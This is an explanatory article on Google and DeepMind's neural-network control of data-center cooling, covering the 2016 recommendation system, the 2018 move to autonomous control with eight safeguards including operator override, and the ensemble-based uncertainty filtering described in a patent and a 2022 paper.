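# Google's AI-controlled data-center cooling: uncertainty filtering, constraint checks and operator override

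## How a data center is cooled, and Google's recommendation system of 2016

A data center is a building full of servers, the computers that run services such as web search, email and video. Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which a cooling plant has to move outdoors around the clock. In 2016 Google and DeepMind, the artificial-intelligence laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, announced that they were using neural networks (programs that learn to make predictions from past examples) to recommend cooling settings to a plant's operators. In 2018 the two companies let the software apply its settings itself, subject to eight safeguards.

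Most of what outsiders know comes from four documents. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced the recommendation system, and *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced direct control. Both are short company posts with few technical details. A 2017 patent application describes the method in more detail. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) fully describes a closely related controller, which DeepMind and Google tested at a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Neither site was a Google data center, so the paper is good evidence of how such a controller can work but weaker evidence of how Google's own cooling plants ran.

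### The path of the heat

Google keeps its server rooms at about 80°F (27°C), warmer than most operators do, according to Data Center Knowledge's *How Google Cools Its Armada of Servers*. Room air enters each server, picks up heat from the components and leaves through fans at the back into a sealed aisle between two rows of racks. Coils of pipe carrying chilled water form the ceiling of that aisle and absorb the heat from the air. Google uses water because it holds more heat than air, and cooling is the largest user of power in a data center after the servers, according to the company's *Cooling the cloud*.

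Pipes carry the heat away from the coils. Google (2012) describes two loops of water, one for the server floor and one that runs to cooling towers on the roof. Heat exchangers transfer heat between the loops through a wall that keeps the water from mixing. In the tower, the warm water meets outside air, a little of it evaporates, and the rest cools and returns to the heat exchangers.

Evaporation can cool water no further than the wet-bulb temperature, which is what a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth would read. It is close to the ordinary air temperature on a humid day and well below it on a dry one. When the wet-bulb temperature is not much lower than that of the warm water, the plant needs a chiller, a refrigeration machine that moves heat from colder water into warmer water. Its compressor uses a lot of electricity. Engineers call it "free cooling" when the weather lets them leave the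 compressor off. Google (2012) had backup chillers at some sites with hot summers, whereas the commercial buildings in the 2022 paper relied on chillers for much of the year. With a chiller running, heat passes from the servers to the air, the chilled water, the chiller, the tower water ("condenser water" in the trade), the cooling tower and finally the outside air.

An operator can adjust this chain at many points. One of the sites that Luo and colleagues controlled had twelve settings, including the water temperature at each of three chillers (from 40 to 52°F), the temperature of the water leaving the towers, the flow of tower water, the pressure in the chilled-water pipes, and the number of chillers, towers and pumps to run.

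The problem is hard because these settings interact. For example, the tower fans use more power to make the water returning from the tower colder, but the chiller then uses less, because it is easier to push heat into colder water. The balance that uses the least power changes with the weather, the amount of heat and the number of machines running. Luo and colleagues observed that the conventional program at their site held the tower water at a fixed target, while their controller chose lower targets on average, and that the lower targets went along with lower power use for the whole plant.

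Warmer tower water can sometimes save energy. Jim Gao's 2014 paper, *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, describes an experiment in which Google raised the temperature of the water supplied to a server floor by 3°F, partly by letting the towers run warmer. Gao was then an engineer on Google's data-center team and later co-wrote both company posts. He compared three weeks of warmer water with a year and a half of cooler water, matching for server load and wet-bulb temperature. When only the towers ran, the warmer water saved energy, because there was no chiller to benefit from cold water and the fans could slow down. In summer, when the chillers ran as well, the saving disappeared. Gao attributed this to the chillers at that site starting only once the towers were already at full capacity.

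The most efficient number of machines to run depends on the type of machine and the cooling load. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of fan speed, so a fan at half speed needs about an eighth of the power. Two towers at half speed therefore move as much air as one at full speed with about a quarter of the electricity, which favors running more towers. Chillers, however, lose efficiency when lightly loaded. In the data that Luo and colleagues collected, two chillers used more energy than one when the cooling load was small, but less when it was four times as large.

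### Setpoints, rules and two measures of efficiency

A **setpoint** is a target value that a simpler local controller works to reach. If an operator gives a chiller a setpoint of 44°F and the water is leaving it at 46°F, the chiller's own controller raises the compressor's output until the water reaches 44°F. The operator doesn't control the compressor directly, and neither did Google's software in 2018. It chose setpoints and on/off states, and older equipment carried them out.

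**Rule-based control**, known in the trade as a "sequence of operations", is the fixed program that normally chooses those setpoints and switches equipment on and off. Two made-up examples of its rules are "run one chiller below 500 tons of cooling and two above it" and "hold the tower water at 65°F". Engineers write the rules from experience and basic physics, but it is difficult to cover every case. Gao gives the example of a toy plant with ten machines and ten possible settings for each in Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, an interview from after he left Google to found a company that sells AI control. The toy plant has ten billion combinations of settings, and a real plant has far more.

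**PUE**, or power usage effectiveness, is the total energy a building uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A building that draws 1,120 kW to run 1,000 kW of computers has a PUE of 1.12. The ideal is 1.0, and anything above that (0.12 here) is overhead, such as cooling, losses in the electrical equipment and lighting. According to Gao, Google's average across all its data centers fell from 1.21 in 2008 to 1.12 in 2013, and the decline was slowing.

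**kW/ton** measures the efficiency of the cooling plant alone. A ton of cooling is the removal of about 3.5 kW of heat, and kW/ton is the electric power the plant uses for each ton, so lower is better. UT-Battelle's slides *HPC Data Center Cooling Design Considerations*, prepared for a US national laboratory, describe a real data center whose computers were producing about 8.1 MW of heat, or 2,300 tons. The plant was running at 0.75 kW/ton, so cooling used about 1,725 kW of electricity.

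The measure matters when reading Google's claims, because the 2016 post uses PUE and cooling energy, while the 2018 post uses kW/ton. PUE also changes for reasons unrelated to how well the cooling is run. It falls as servers get busier, because some of the overhead is fixed, and Gao warned that, as a ratio, it does not show a facility's total energy use.

### Gao's 2014 model of PUE

Gao built the first version as a "20 percent project", Google's term for work outside an employee's official job, after teaching himself machine learning from an online course. He wanted a model that could predict a data center's PUE from its current conditions and settings, so that engineers could test a change on the model before making it in the plant.

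The network took in 19 numbers. Some described the work to do and the weather: server load, outdoor temperature, humidity, wind speed and direction. Others described the plant: how many pumps, towers and chillers were running, how fast the pumps turned, and the setpoints for tower water and chilled water. These passed through five layers of 50 simple units each, and a single number came out, the predicted PUE. Training adjusted the network's internal weights, θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

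J(θ) = (1/2m) × [ Σ (predicted PUE − measured PUE)² + λ Σ θ² ]

Here m is the number of past readings. The second sum penalizes large weights, which discourages the network from memorizing noise. Gao set the strength of this penalty, λ, to 0.001. He shuffled 184,435 readings, taken five minutes apart over roughly two years, then trained the network on 70 percent of them and held back the other 30 percent for checking.

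On the held-back readings, the average error was 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Joe Kava, then Google's vice president for data centers, advertised this as 99.6 percent accuracy in *Better data centers through machine learning* (Kava, 2014). The figure is correct, since 0.004 is about 0.4 percent of a PUE of 1.1, but it is flattering because PUE cannot fall below 1.0. Only the 0.1 of overhead can be reduced, and the error is 4 percent of that. The error is also about as large as the 0.005 gain from the 3°F experiment.

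The shuffling is a bigger worry. Conditions in a data center change little in five minutes, so a held-back reading from 2:05 in the afternoon would usually have had nearly identical readings from 2:00 and 2:10 in the training set. Gao had a sensible reason to shuffle, which was to avoid favoring older or newer data, but it means the 0.004 error describes the model's accuracy in conditions very close to those in its training data. Someone searching for better settings will tend to propose combinations the plant has rarely or never run. Gao noted that the error grew at PUE values above 1.14, where he had little data, and left it to analysts and operators to judge the predictions.

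Still, the model was useful. It predicted the gain from the 3°F change before measurements confirmed it. When an electrical upgrade forced Google to move about 40 percent of a site's server traffic elsewhere for several days, staff used the model's simulations and their own knowledge to choose new settings. These cut PUE by about 0.02 compared with the previous configuration. Local teams also found wrongly configured gas meters because actual PUE was well above the model's prediction.

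People made every decision in these cases. Kava told Data Center Knowledge (*Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency*, 2014) that he still wanted engineers to review the recommendations. Their review was necessary because the model predicted only PUE, so a setting that saved energy by letting the servers overheat would have scored well.

### The 2016 system

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Gao says the next step began in early 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. He emailed Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, to suggest that running a cooling plant was a similar game, with a score to improve, moves to make and rules to follow. Within months the two teams had a new system.

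Evans and Gao describe three **ensembles** of neural networks, which they trained on historical readings from thousands of sensors (temperatures, power, pump speeds, setpoints). An ensemble is several networks trained to make the same prediction. One ensemble predicted the average future PUE, so it could rank possible settings by how much energy they would save. The other two predicted the temperature and pressure in the data center over the next hour. They simulated the effects of following the PUE ensemble's recommendations, so that the system could reject any that would take the plant outside its operating limits.

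In a made-up example, the PUE ensemble predicts that slowing two pumps would lower PUE the most, from 1.12 to 1.10. The temperature ensemble predicts that this would bring the water supply to 82°F within forty minutes, above the 80°F limit. Unlike the 2014 model, which had no such check, the system drops that option and takes the next best one that stays within the temperature and pressure limits.

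This protection depends on the accuracy of the temperature and pressure predictions, but Evans and Gao give error figures for neither. They also don't say how the system generated its candidate settings, what the limits were, or whether it used disagreement among the networks in an ensemble, which the 2018 system treated as a warning sign.

In 2016 the software recommended actions, and people made the final check before carrying them out. Gamble and Gao wrote in 2018 that operators had vetted and implemented the system's actions, and Gao says in the interview that experts like himself reviewed the recommendations and applied them by hand. Press coverage at the time gave a different impression. Data Center Knowledge's *Google Cuts Its Giant Electricity Bill With DeepMind-Powered AI* (2016), a Bloomberg story, described the software as "in control" of parts of Google's data centers and quoted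 DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis saying that it controlled about 120 variables. The graph in the 2016 post also uses the word "control". The accounts by the people who built the system are more reliable because they are more specific and agree with each other.

### The live test and its numbers

Evans and Gao tested the system on a working data center. Their graph of a typical day shows PUE dropping sharply when the recommendations are turned on, staying low, and jumping back up when they are turned off. They report a consistent 40 percent cut in cooling energy, a 15 percent cut in "overall PUE overhead", and the site's lowest PUE to date.

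The 40 and the 15 are two views of one saving. If cooling makes up a share *c* of the overhead, and nothing else changes, then cutting cooling energy by 40 percent cuts the overhead by 0.40 × *c*. Setting that equal to 0.15 gives *c* = 0.375, so cooling was about three eighths of the overhead, and electrical losses and everything else made up the remaining five eighths. The post does not disclose the site's PUE. With Google's 2013 average of 1.12 as a stand-in, the sums for 1,000 kW of computing look like this:

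| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | 1,000 kW | 1,000 kW |
| Cooling | 45 kW | 27 kW |
| Other overhead | 75 kW | 75 kW |
| Total | 1,120 kW | 1,102 kW |
| PUE | 1.12 | 1.102 |

The plant saves 18 kW, which is 40 percent of the cooling energy, 15 percent of the overhead and about 1.6 percent of the building's electricity. Cutting the building's electricity use by about 1.6 percent is worthwhile for a company with Google's power bill, but it is much less than the headline figure of 40 percent.

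People have misread the 15 percent cut in overhead ever since. eWeek's *Google Uses AI to Save Energy in Its Data Centers* (2016) reported it as a cut in overall energy use. That is impossible at a PUE of 1.12, where removing all the overhead would save less than 11 percent. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still described it as a 15 percent improvement in PUE itself, which would lower 1.12 to 0.95, below the theoretical minimum of 1. The Bloomberg story's claim that the system cut total power use by "several percentage points" is harder to judge. A building would need a starting PUE of about 1.25 for a 15 percent cut in overhead to save even 3 percent of its electricity. One site could have been that inefficient, though it would have been unusual for Google by then.

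The on/off graph is fairly convincing evidence that the recommendations had an effect, because weather and server load don't normally jump at the moment someone turns a system on or off. The test is a much weaker measure of how much energy the system would save over a year. Evans and Gao don't name the site or give the length of the trial, the season, the server load, or what the plant was doing in the "off" periods. Outdoor conditions and server load were the two biggest influences on PUE in Gao's 2014 analysis, and the post shows no adjustment for either. The post also describes the 40 percent figure inconsistently, as "up to 40 percent" near the top and "consistently" 40 percent further down. Gao later said that the pilot covered "a couple of data centers", but the post describes only one.

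For comparison, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between their controller and the conventional program for three months, discarded data from the two hours after each switch, and compared only hours with similar weather and load. Google may have been equally careful in 2016, but readers can't tell from its blog post.

The post gives even less detail about safety. It doesn't report how often the temperature and pressure predictions blocked a recommendation, how often operators refused one, or whether the plant ever went outside its limits during the test. Gao says in the interview that the system respected exactly the limits that engineers had already set, including how quickly a chiller could turn on and off and the minimum speed of the pumps, but he gives no measurements. Because operators reviewed each recommendation first, the results don't show what the software would have done alone.

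Evans and Gao promised to explain their method in "an upcoming publication", but no such paper seems to have appeared. The nearest candidate, *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018), has different authors and deals with temperature and airflow on the server floor. The 2022 paper, written mostly by people at DeepMind and Google, builds directly on the data-center work and cites the 2018 blog post as the source for that work. It would surely have cited a proper technical account if one had existed.

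A complaint from the plant operators pushed the project forward. The operators had learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load over more equipment instead of less. Gao recalls standing with operators at a site in Iowa, looking at advice that all of them thought must be wrong, trying it anyway and watching energy use fall. But someone had to read and judge each recommendation and type it in, and by Gao's account the operators grew tired of checking their email about every 15 minutes for the next one. They told the developers that the system took "too much operator effort and supervision", and asked whether they could get similar savings without applying the settings by hand.

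## The move to direct control in 2018

Mustafa Suleyman and Joe Kava decided to let the software apply its own settings, Gao says in the Sequoia Capital interview. This was a change for Kava. In 2014, when he was promoting Gao's PUE model, Data Center Knowledge reported that the new tools would not take over management of any Google data center. Operators wanted the change to relieve tedium, and according to 9to5Google, they also wanted finer, more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes.

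Nobody on the project knew whether software in the cloud, running on Google's own servers outside the plant's control system, could run heavy machinery. To prepare for a test, Google's engineers programmed some of the plant's small industrial computers themselves and modified its building management system. Gao recalls standing beside a bus-sized chiller at a 90-megawatt data center with Veda Panneershelvam, an engineer who had worked on AlphaGo. Panneershelvam submitted a code change from his laptop, and the chiller started. The test showed that a command could get from the cloud to a machine, but the team still had the harder problem of choosing good commands.

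Gamble and Gao announced direct control on August 17, 2018. Google's own blog published nearly the same text as *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018), with Amanda Gasparik, a Google data-center engineer, as a third author. The system was already running by then. Their performance graph starts in September 2017, at a point they describe as the launch of autonomous control.

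### The five-minute cycle

Gamble and Gao describe a loop that repeats every five minutes:

1. Software in the cloud pulls a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards combinations that it is unsure about or that would break a safety limit, and picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
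4. It sends that choice to the data center.
5. The data center's own control system checks the choice against a separate set of limits.
6. If the choice passes, the local system puts it into effect.

Here is a made-up cycle. At 2:00 the plant is running two chillers with the tower water at 65°F, and the server room must stay below 82°F. The software considers four options:

| Option | Predicted kW/ton | Predicted room temperature | Do the networks agree? |
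| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change nothing | 0.60 | 79°F | Yes |
| Cool the tower water to 61°F | 0.57 | 79°F | Yes |
| Cool the tower water to 61°F and stop one chiller | 0.51 | 85°F | Yes |
| Slow the pumps by half | 0.50 | 81°F | No |

Slowing the pumps appears to use the least energy, but the neural networks' predictions for it differ too much, so the software rejects it. It also rejects stopping a chiller, which would overheat the room. The remaining option is to make the tower water colder, so the software sends the plant a setting of 61°F. The local control system accepts it because it is within the allowed range of 58 to 75°F, and the tower fans speed up to reach it. At 2:05 the software takes a new snapshot and repeats the process.

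Because the process repeats, new readings start to show within minutes if a prediction was wrong, and the software can then choose a different action. Some actions are harder to reverse because a plant limits how quickly chillers can be turned on and off.

A control loop that runs every five minutes allows up to 288 decisions a day, compared with about 96 for operators who checked their email every 15 minutes. Gamble and Gao do not explain how the software searches the "billions" of possible actions they mention, or how far ahead the networks predict. In 2016, the temperature and pressure networks predicted one hour ahead.

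### What Google handed over

Google let the software choose the cooling plant's settings and apply them. Gamble and Gao do not list the settings, but examples from people at Google at the time suggest what they were. Dan Fuenffinger, a data-center operator, said the system had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal. In written answers for Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, Gao mentioned spreading the load over more equipment and reducing the water flow where conventional logic would increase it. The software evidently had some control over water temperatures, flow and the number of machines running, much like the controller in the 2022 paper.

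Operators could still set the limits and end AI control. The local controllers were still responsible for reaching each setpoint, and rule-based control stayed installed as a backup.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Gao gives a good reason to leave the lower layers alone. He says that using AI to decide how fast a valve opens would be "a terrible application" because a fixed program already does that well, and he estimates that fixed rules are fine for about 90 percent of such a control system. He compares the software of his company, Phaidra, to a general who sends orders to troops on the ground. He is describing Phaidra's product, but the Google system he helped build divided the work in the same way.

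Some of the press described a much bigger handover. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2* (2018) told readers that Google was letting DeepMind "fully control its data centers". SiliconANGLE (2018) was closer, reporting that the AI could take over the cooling task entirely but worked under human supervision. That puts the 2018 system in the middle column here:

| | Advice (Google, 2016) | Supervised control (Google, 2018) | Unsupervised control |
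| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the settings? | Software | Software | Software |
| Who applies them? | Operators | Software | Software |
| When can a person stop a bad choice? | Before it takes effect | Usually after, by ending AI control | Nobody is there to stop it |
| What happens if the operator is busy? | Nothing changes | The new settings take effect | The new settings take effect |

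The bottom row shows the biggest change from 2016. The earlier system only gave advice, so the plant stayed as it was unless an operator acted, whereas the 2018 system keeps controlling the plant unless an operator intervenes.

Gamble and Gao say that the AI works under "expert supervision", but they don't say how many people watch it, whether those people see a setting before it takes effect, or how often they have stepped in. The supervisors are very unlikely to have reviewed every setting. Peter Pellerzi, an engineer on Google's data-center construction team, says in *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, a Google podcast, that a person who had to adjust the knobs every two minutes would lose their mind. Supervision at this speed probably means watching the plant's condition and investigating anything unusual.

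The press reported one such case shortly before the announcement. During a tornado watch, the AI at a Midwestern data center changed the plant's settings in a way that the operators found counterintuitive, according to an extract from Data Center Knowledge in Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018). On closer inspection, the change was the right way to save energy in those conditions. This is a favorable anecdote about a single event, but it also shows that such a system is hard to supervise, because a clever setting and a faulty one can look the same at first.

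### The eight safeguards

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards in no particular order. This table sorts them by when they act:

| When it acts | Safeguard | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the software sends an action | Uncertainty filter | Removes actions that the software has low confidence in |
| Before sending, and again before the plant applies the action | Two-layer verification | Checks the action against one set of limits in the cloud and another at the site |
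| Before the plant applies the action | Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software and the plant in contact |
| After something has gone wrong | Continuous monitoring | Looks for violations of the safety limits |
| After something has gone wrong | Automatic failover | Puts the plant into a neutral state if AI control violates a limit |
| After something has gone wrong | Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
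| After something has gone wrong | Rule-based control as backup | Runs the plant when AI control ends |
| After something has gone wrong | Human override | Lets operators end AI control, with priority over any AI action |

A few of these don't fit neatly. Monitoring runs all the time but has an effect only once the plant breaks a limit, and operators can use the override even when nothing is wrong. Gamble and Gao give constant communication a single line, so its purpose is a guess. Most likely, it lets each side notice quickly if the other stops communicating.

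Five of the eight safeguards deal with trouble that has already started, so the designers evidently expected some bad settings to get past the earlier checks. Some of the safeguards also depend on others. Automatic failover can begin only after monitoring detects a violation, and smooth transfer is a feature of the failover. If monitoring misses a problem, neither helps, and the plant depends on an operator noticing.

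### The narrower operating regime

Google also restricted the range of settings the AI could choose from. Gamble and Gao say they "purposefully constrained" the system to "a narrower operating regime" for safety and reliability, and that this trades off against energy savings. They don't say what it was narrower than. They could mean the range the equipment can physically handle, or the range the 2016 system could recommend.

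The trade-off follows from simple mathematics. Let *A* be all the settings that the equipment allows, *B* the smaller set open to the AI, and *E* the energy use of a setting. Then:

min *E* over *B* ≥ min *E* over *A*

The best option in the smaller set can match the best option overall but never beat it. For a made-up example, suppose a plant's energy use depends only on the temperature *T* of its tower water, in °F:

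kW/ton = 0.50 + 0.0005 × (*T* − 58)²

The ideal water temperature is 58°F, at which cooling uses 0.500 kW/ton. The old rules hold the water at 70°F, which uses 0.572 kW/ton. If Google lets the AI go no lower than 62°F, it can reach 0.508 kW/ton, which captures 0.064 of the possible 0.072 saving, or 89 percent. With a limit of 66°F, it can reach only 0.532 kW/ton and captures 56 percent. On a warmer day, when the ideal might be 67°F, neither limit would waste any energy. The energy wasted by a narrow range therefore depends on how often the best setting lies outside it, and how far.

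In return, Google gets a margin for error. If a prediction is off by a couple of degrees, the plant may exceed the AI's limit but stay well within the equipment's limit. A narrow range can also keep the software near conditions the plant has often run in, for which its neural networks have the most training data.

Gao's own argument for using AI, however, favors trying unfamiliar settings. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he says that operators have explored only about 0.00001 percent of the possible ways to run a modern data center, and that there must be better ones among the rest. The percentage is surely rhetorical, but the reasoning is sound. The largest savings may come from unfamiliar settings, where the predictions are also least trustworthy.

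Gamble and Gao do not say how much energy saving was lost by using the narrower range. Subtracting the 2018 saving of around 30 percent from the 2016 figure of 40 percent would not give a reliable estimate, because the two figures are based on different measures and baselines, and quite possibly different sites.

Google planned to widen the operating range "as the technology matures", but gave no date and no test that the system would have to pass first. Its *Environmental Report 2019* reprinted the passage about the narrower regime without the sentence about expanding it. That sentence may have been cut for length, since the reprint is shorter throughout. Google does not seem to have said since whether it widened the range.

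### Where the system has run since 2018

In August 2018 the system was running in "multiple" Google data centers, and Gao told Trellis that the company planned to extend it to more. Google has never published a count or a list of sites. It owned and operated 15 data centers when it published the 2019 report, so the system could have been running in anywhere from two to nearly all of them.

The 2019 report is weaker evidence than it looks because its statements that the system is running in multiple data centers and has been in place "for only a matter of months" come word for word from the 2018 announcement. A slightly later Google post, *Data centers are more energy efficient than ever*, is more useful because it includes results for the whole of 2019. It describes the AI as "directly controlling data center cooling" and saving around 30 percent on average, but the wording is fairly loose,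 since the same sentence also calls the AI a "recommendation system".

Google's average PUE doesn't show how widely the company used the system. If cooling makes up three eighths of the overhead, as the 2016 figures imply, then cutting cooling energy by 30 percent at every site would lower a PUE of 1.12 only to about 1.107. Google's average was 1.11 in 2018, 1.10 in 2019 and 1.09 in 2025. A full rollout could explain a drop that small, but so could many other improvements.

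Some of the people who built the system left soon after the announcement. Gao and Panneershelvam founded Phaidra in 2019 with Katie Hoffman, an industrial-controls expert, according to Phaidra's *Built on operational expertise*. Data Phoenix's *Phaidra, whose technology keeps data centers power-efficient, raised $12M in new funding* later called DeepMind Energy, the group that Gao had led, "now-defunct". Google does not appear to have confirmed this, and its data-center staff could have kept the software running without the group. Gao's later interviews are good evidence of how the system began, but not of its current state.

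The best recent evidence is a podcast interview that Pellerzi recorded in early 2025. He says Google has been using machine learning to run its cooling plants "for several years", and he describes watching it work. The system turns a chiller down, which puzzles onlookers, and then speeds up the fans and pumps a little to get the same cooling with less power. It relies partly on a forecast of the weather two hours ahead, which Gamble and Gao don't mention. This suggests Google either developed the 2018 system further or replaced it with a similar one.

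Pellerzi says he is not an expert on this subject, and he does not name any sites or say how much authority the software has or which safeguards remain. But he works on these buildings and speaks about the system in the present tense, so some version was probably still running in 2025.

The available record of the system ends there. In July 2026, Google's web page *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gave the 2025 PUE for its data centers but did not mention AI control of cooling. The published highlights of Google's 2026 environmental report attribute avoided emissions to measures such as more efficient hardware and software and purchases of clean energy (Google, 2026). Both pages are short and could easily have left out a system that was still running.

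Trade publications have relied on older material. Data Centre Magazine claimed in January 2026 that Google had deployed DeepMind's networks across its global fleet beginning in 2016. Google's statements don't support that. The 2016 trial covered a couple of sites at most, and in 2018 the company wrote only of "multiple" data centers. *AI cooling optimization* (2026), by Uptime Institute, a research firm that advises data-center operators, still described the 2016 result as the industry's best-known benchmark.

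Pellerzi explains that the newest chips produce too much heat for fans to remove, so Google pumps liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. Google Cloud's *Agile AI architectures* (2025) describes Project Deschutes, a liquid-cooling design that Google has shared with the industry. Networks trained on past sensor data from an older, air-cooled building would probably need new data before they could control a liquid-cooled one.

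## How the system scores its confidence and removes uncertain actions

In the main text of the 2018 announcement, Gamble and Gao describe the uncertainty filter in three sentences and call it a "simple" method. They write that the AI agent "calculates its confidence that this is a good action" for every potential action and drops those with low confidence, so that the system implements only high-confidence actions.

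Gamble and Gao don't give the threshold for low confidence or explain how the software calculates confidence. It could be a probability, such as the share of the neural networks that predict an improvement, or a measure of how far apart the networks' predictions are. It is also unclear whether a "good" action is one that saves energy, keeps the plant within its limits, or both. The difference would matter a great deal to an operator, because a setting with an uncertain energy saving might waste some electricity, while one with an uncertain effect on temperature might overheat the servers.

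### The technical sources

Two documents fill in some of the gaps, but neither describes the 2018 system itself.

The older one is a patent, *Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020). It describes software that predicts a data center's PUE under different settings and picks the best settings. DeepMind filed the application in January 2017, about eight months before Google's graph of autonomous control begins, and the US patent office granted it in May 2020. The first two inventors, Evans and Gao, also announced the recommendation system in *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (2016), published on both Google's and DeepMind's blogs. The patent covers both advice and direct control, since the software can either send its chosen settings to an operator or apply them itself. It is probably close to what the team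 had built in 2016 and what it was planning next. But inventors have an incentive to cover as many variations as they can, and much of the text describes what the system "can" do or does "in some implementations", so the patent is evidence of a design and not of what Google ran.

The 2022 paper gives far more detail about its controller, BCOOLER, which ran in real buildings. Luo and colleagues call its core algorithm "similar to" the one that controlled cooling in Google's data centers, with some differences. BCOOLER manages several chillers and decides how many chillers and pumps to run, which they present as additions to the Google system. If so, the equipment that Google's software switched on to spread the cooling load was probably cooling towers. The additions give BCOOLER many more possible actions and more limits to respect. Cooling demand also changes often in a commercial building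 as people come and go, whereas they describe it as relatively stable in a Google data center. To handle these differences, they chose the networks' inputs by hand, added rules for enforcing constraints, and found a way to prune the list of candidate actions.

None of the listed differences involves the ensemble or how the algorithm uses its uncertainty. Most of the paper's authors worked at DeepMind or Google and could have known the earlier system well, so the paper is the better source on how Google's filter worked. Where the patent and the paper agree, the 2018 system probably worked the same way, though any single detail could have been different.

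Luo and colleagues don't list the amount of data among the differences between the two systems. Gamble and Gao's graph shows the training data growing to more than 80 million examples by July 2018, while BCOOLER collected about 10,000 a month. The two counts may not measure the same thing, since a plant that takes one snapshot every five minutes produces only about 105,000 a year. Still, Google's data-center system probably had much more data to learn from.

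### How an ensemble measures uncertainty

A neural network produces a prediction for any settings, including ones the plant has never run, and the prediction alone doesn't show whether it is a guess. Comparing the predictions of an ensemble, such as ten networks trained on the same task, helps show this. The predictions are close together where there is plenty of data, because the networks all have to fit the same readings, and differ more where there is little data, because many different curves fit it equally well.

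In a made-up example, a plant has nearly always kept its tower water between 62 and 70°F. For 66°F, the ten networks predict that cooling will use between 398 and 402 kW. For 52°F, their predictions range from 340 to 460 kW. The average might be 400 kW in both cases, but only the prediction for 66°F deserves much trust.

Both documents summarize the predictions with two numbers, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. If *f₁* to *f₁₀* are the ten predictions for one action:

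μ = (1/10) × Σ *fᵢ*

σ = √[ (1/10) × Σ (*fᵢ* − μ)² ]

The method works only if the networks differ, because ten identical networks would always agree. Evans and colleagues train each network on its own random sample of the historical readings, drawn with replacement, so some readings appear several times in a sample and others don't appear at all (on average, a sample contains about 63 percent of the original readings). They also allow networks with different architectures. Luo and colleagues use the same architecture and data for all ten networks, but start each network from different random weights and feed it the data in a different order.

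The standard deviation measures disagreement, which is not the same as error, since ten networks can agree on a wrong answer.

Uncertainty matters more to a system that searches for the best action than to one that only makes forecasts. Suppose 1,000 settings would all give a true PUE of 1.100, and the network's prediction for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.005. The lowest prediction will typically be about 1.084, so the software will choose that setting and predict a large saving that doesn't exist. This error grows with the number of options searched, and Gamble and Gao's software had billions. The settings with the least reliable predictions are also the most likely to be chosen.

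### The design in the patent

Evans and colleagues call one combination of settings a "setting slate". Their example has a tower setpoint of 68 degrees, a bypass valve at 27 degrees, condenser-water pumps at 500 rpm and ten cooling units running. To list the possible slates, the software cuts each continuous setting into steps and forms every combination. A valve that ranges from 0 to 1, for instance, gets the 21 values 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on. Seven settings with 21 values each would make about 1.8 billion combinations, so such a list could easily be the source of the "billions" in the 2018 post.

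The software then works through the list:

1. Separate networks, called constraint models, predict quantities such as the water temperature and pressure over the next hour for each slate.
2. The software removes every slate that these models predict will break a limit.
3. An ensemble of about ten networks predicts the average future PUE for each remaining slate.
4. The software ranks the slates by the mean of the ten predictions, adjusted for their standard deviation, and picks the best.

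The adjustment depends on what the software is trying to do. Normally it is trying to save energy, which engineers call **exploitation**, and it gives each slate this score, where lower is better:

mean PUE + λ × standard deviation

**Exploration** means deliberately choosing an action with an uncertain effect in order to learn from the result. The sign then flips:

mean PUE − λ × standard deviation

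The constant λ, which is unrelated to the λ in Gao's 2014 model, sets how much the uncertainty counts. Evans and colleagues don't give its value or say how often the software should explore.

Accounting for uncertainty is optional in this design. The patent's broadest claim requires constraint models and an ensemble, but software could satisfy it by ranking slates on the mean alone. Only narrower claims add the adjustment for disagreement. In step 2, the software compares a predicted temperature with the limit and keeps or removes the slate, and the inventors don't describe any allowance for uncertainty there. An allowance would have been easy to add, since they mention that a constraint can have several models.

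The system can retrain its networks on what happened after a change, either once it has enough new results or when its predictions get worse. The inventors also suggest moving trained models from one data center to another, although they note elsewhere that each data center is unique and the best settings for one may not suit another.

### The 2022 algorithm, step by step

Luo and colleagues retrained BCOOLER's networks every day on all the data collected so far. Each network takes in 50 sensor readings and 12 settings and makes 25 predictions. One is the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 are the highest or lowest values that particular sensors will reach in that time, and each of these values has a limit. The software can only predict whether an action will satisfy these limits, which are called observation constraints. It can check the limits on the settings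 themselves, called action constraints, with certainty.

Every five minutes, the controller goes through these steps:

1. It generates up to about 100,000 candidate actions that satisfy all the action constraints.
2. Each of the ten networks makes its 25 predictions for every candidate. The software calculates the mean and standard deviation for energy (μ_E and σ_E) and for each sensor that has a limit (μ_c and σ_c).
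3. It removes every candidate for which μ_c + α × σ_c is greater than *u*, the limit for that sensor.
4. It draws a random number between 0 and 1.
5. If the number is 0.05 or more, it exploits, choosing the candidate with the lowest value of μ_E + α × σ_E.
6. If the number is below 0.05, it explores. It picks a remaining candidate at random, with better odds for those that have a low value of μ_E − α × σ_E.
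7. It sends the chosen action to the building's control system.

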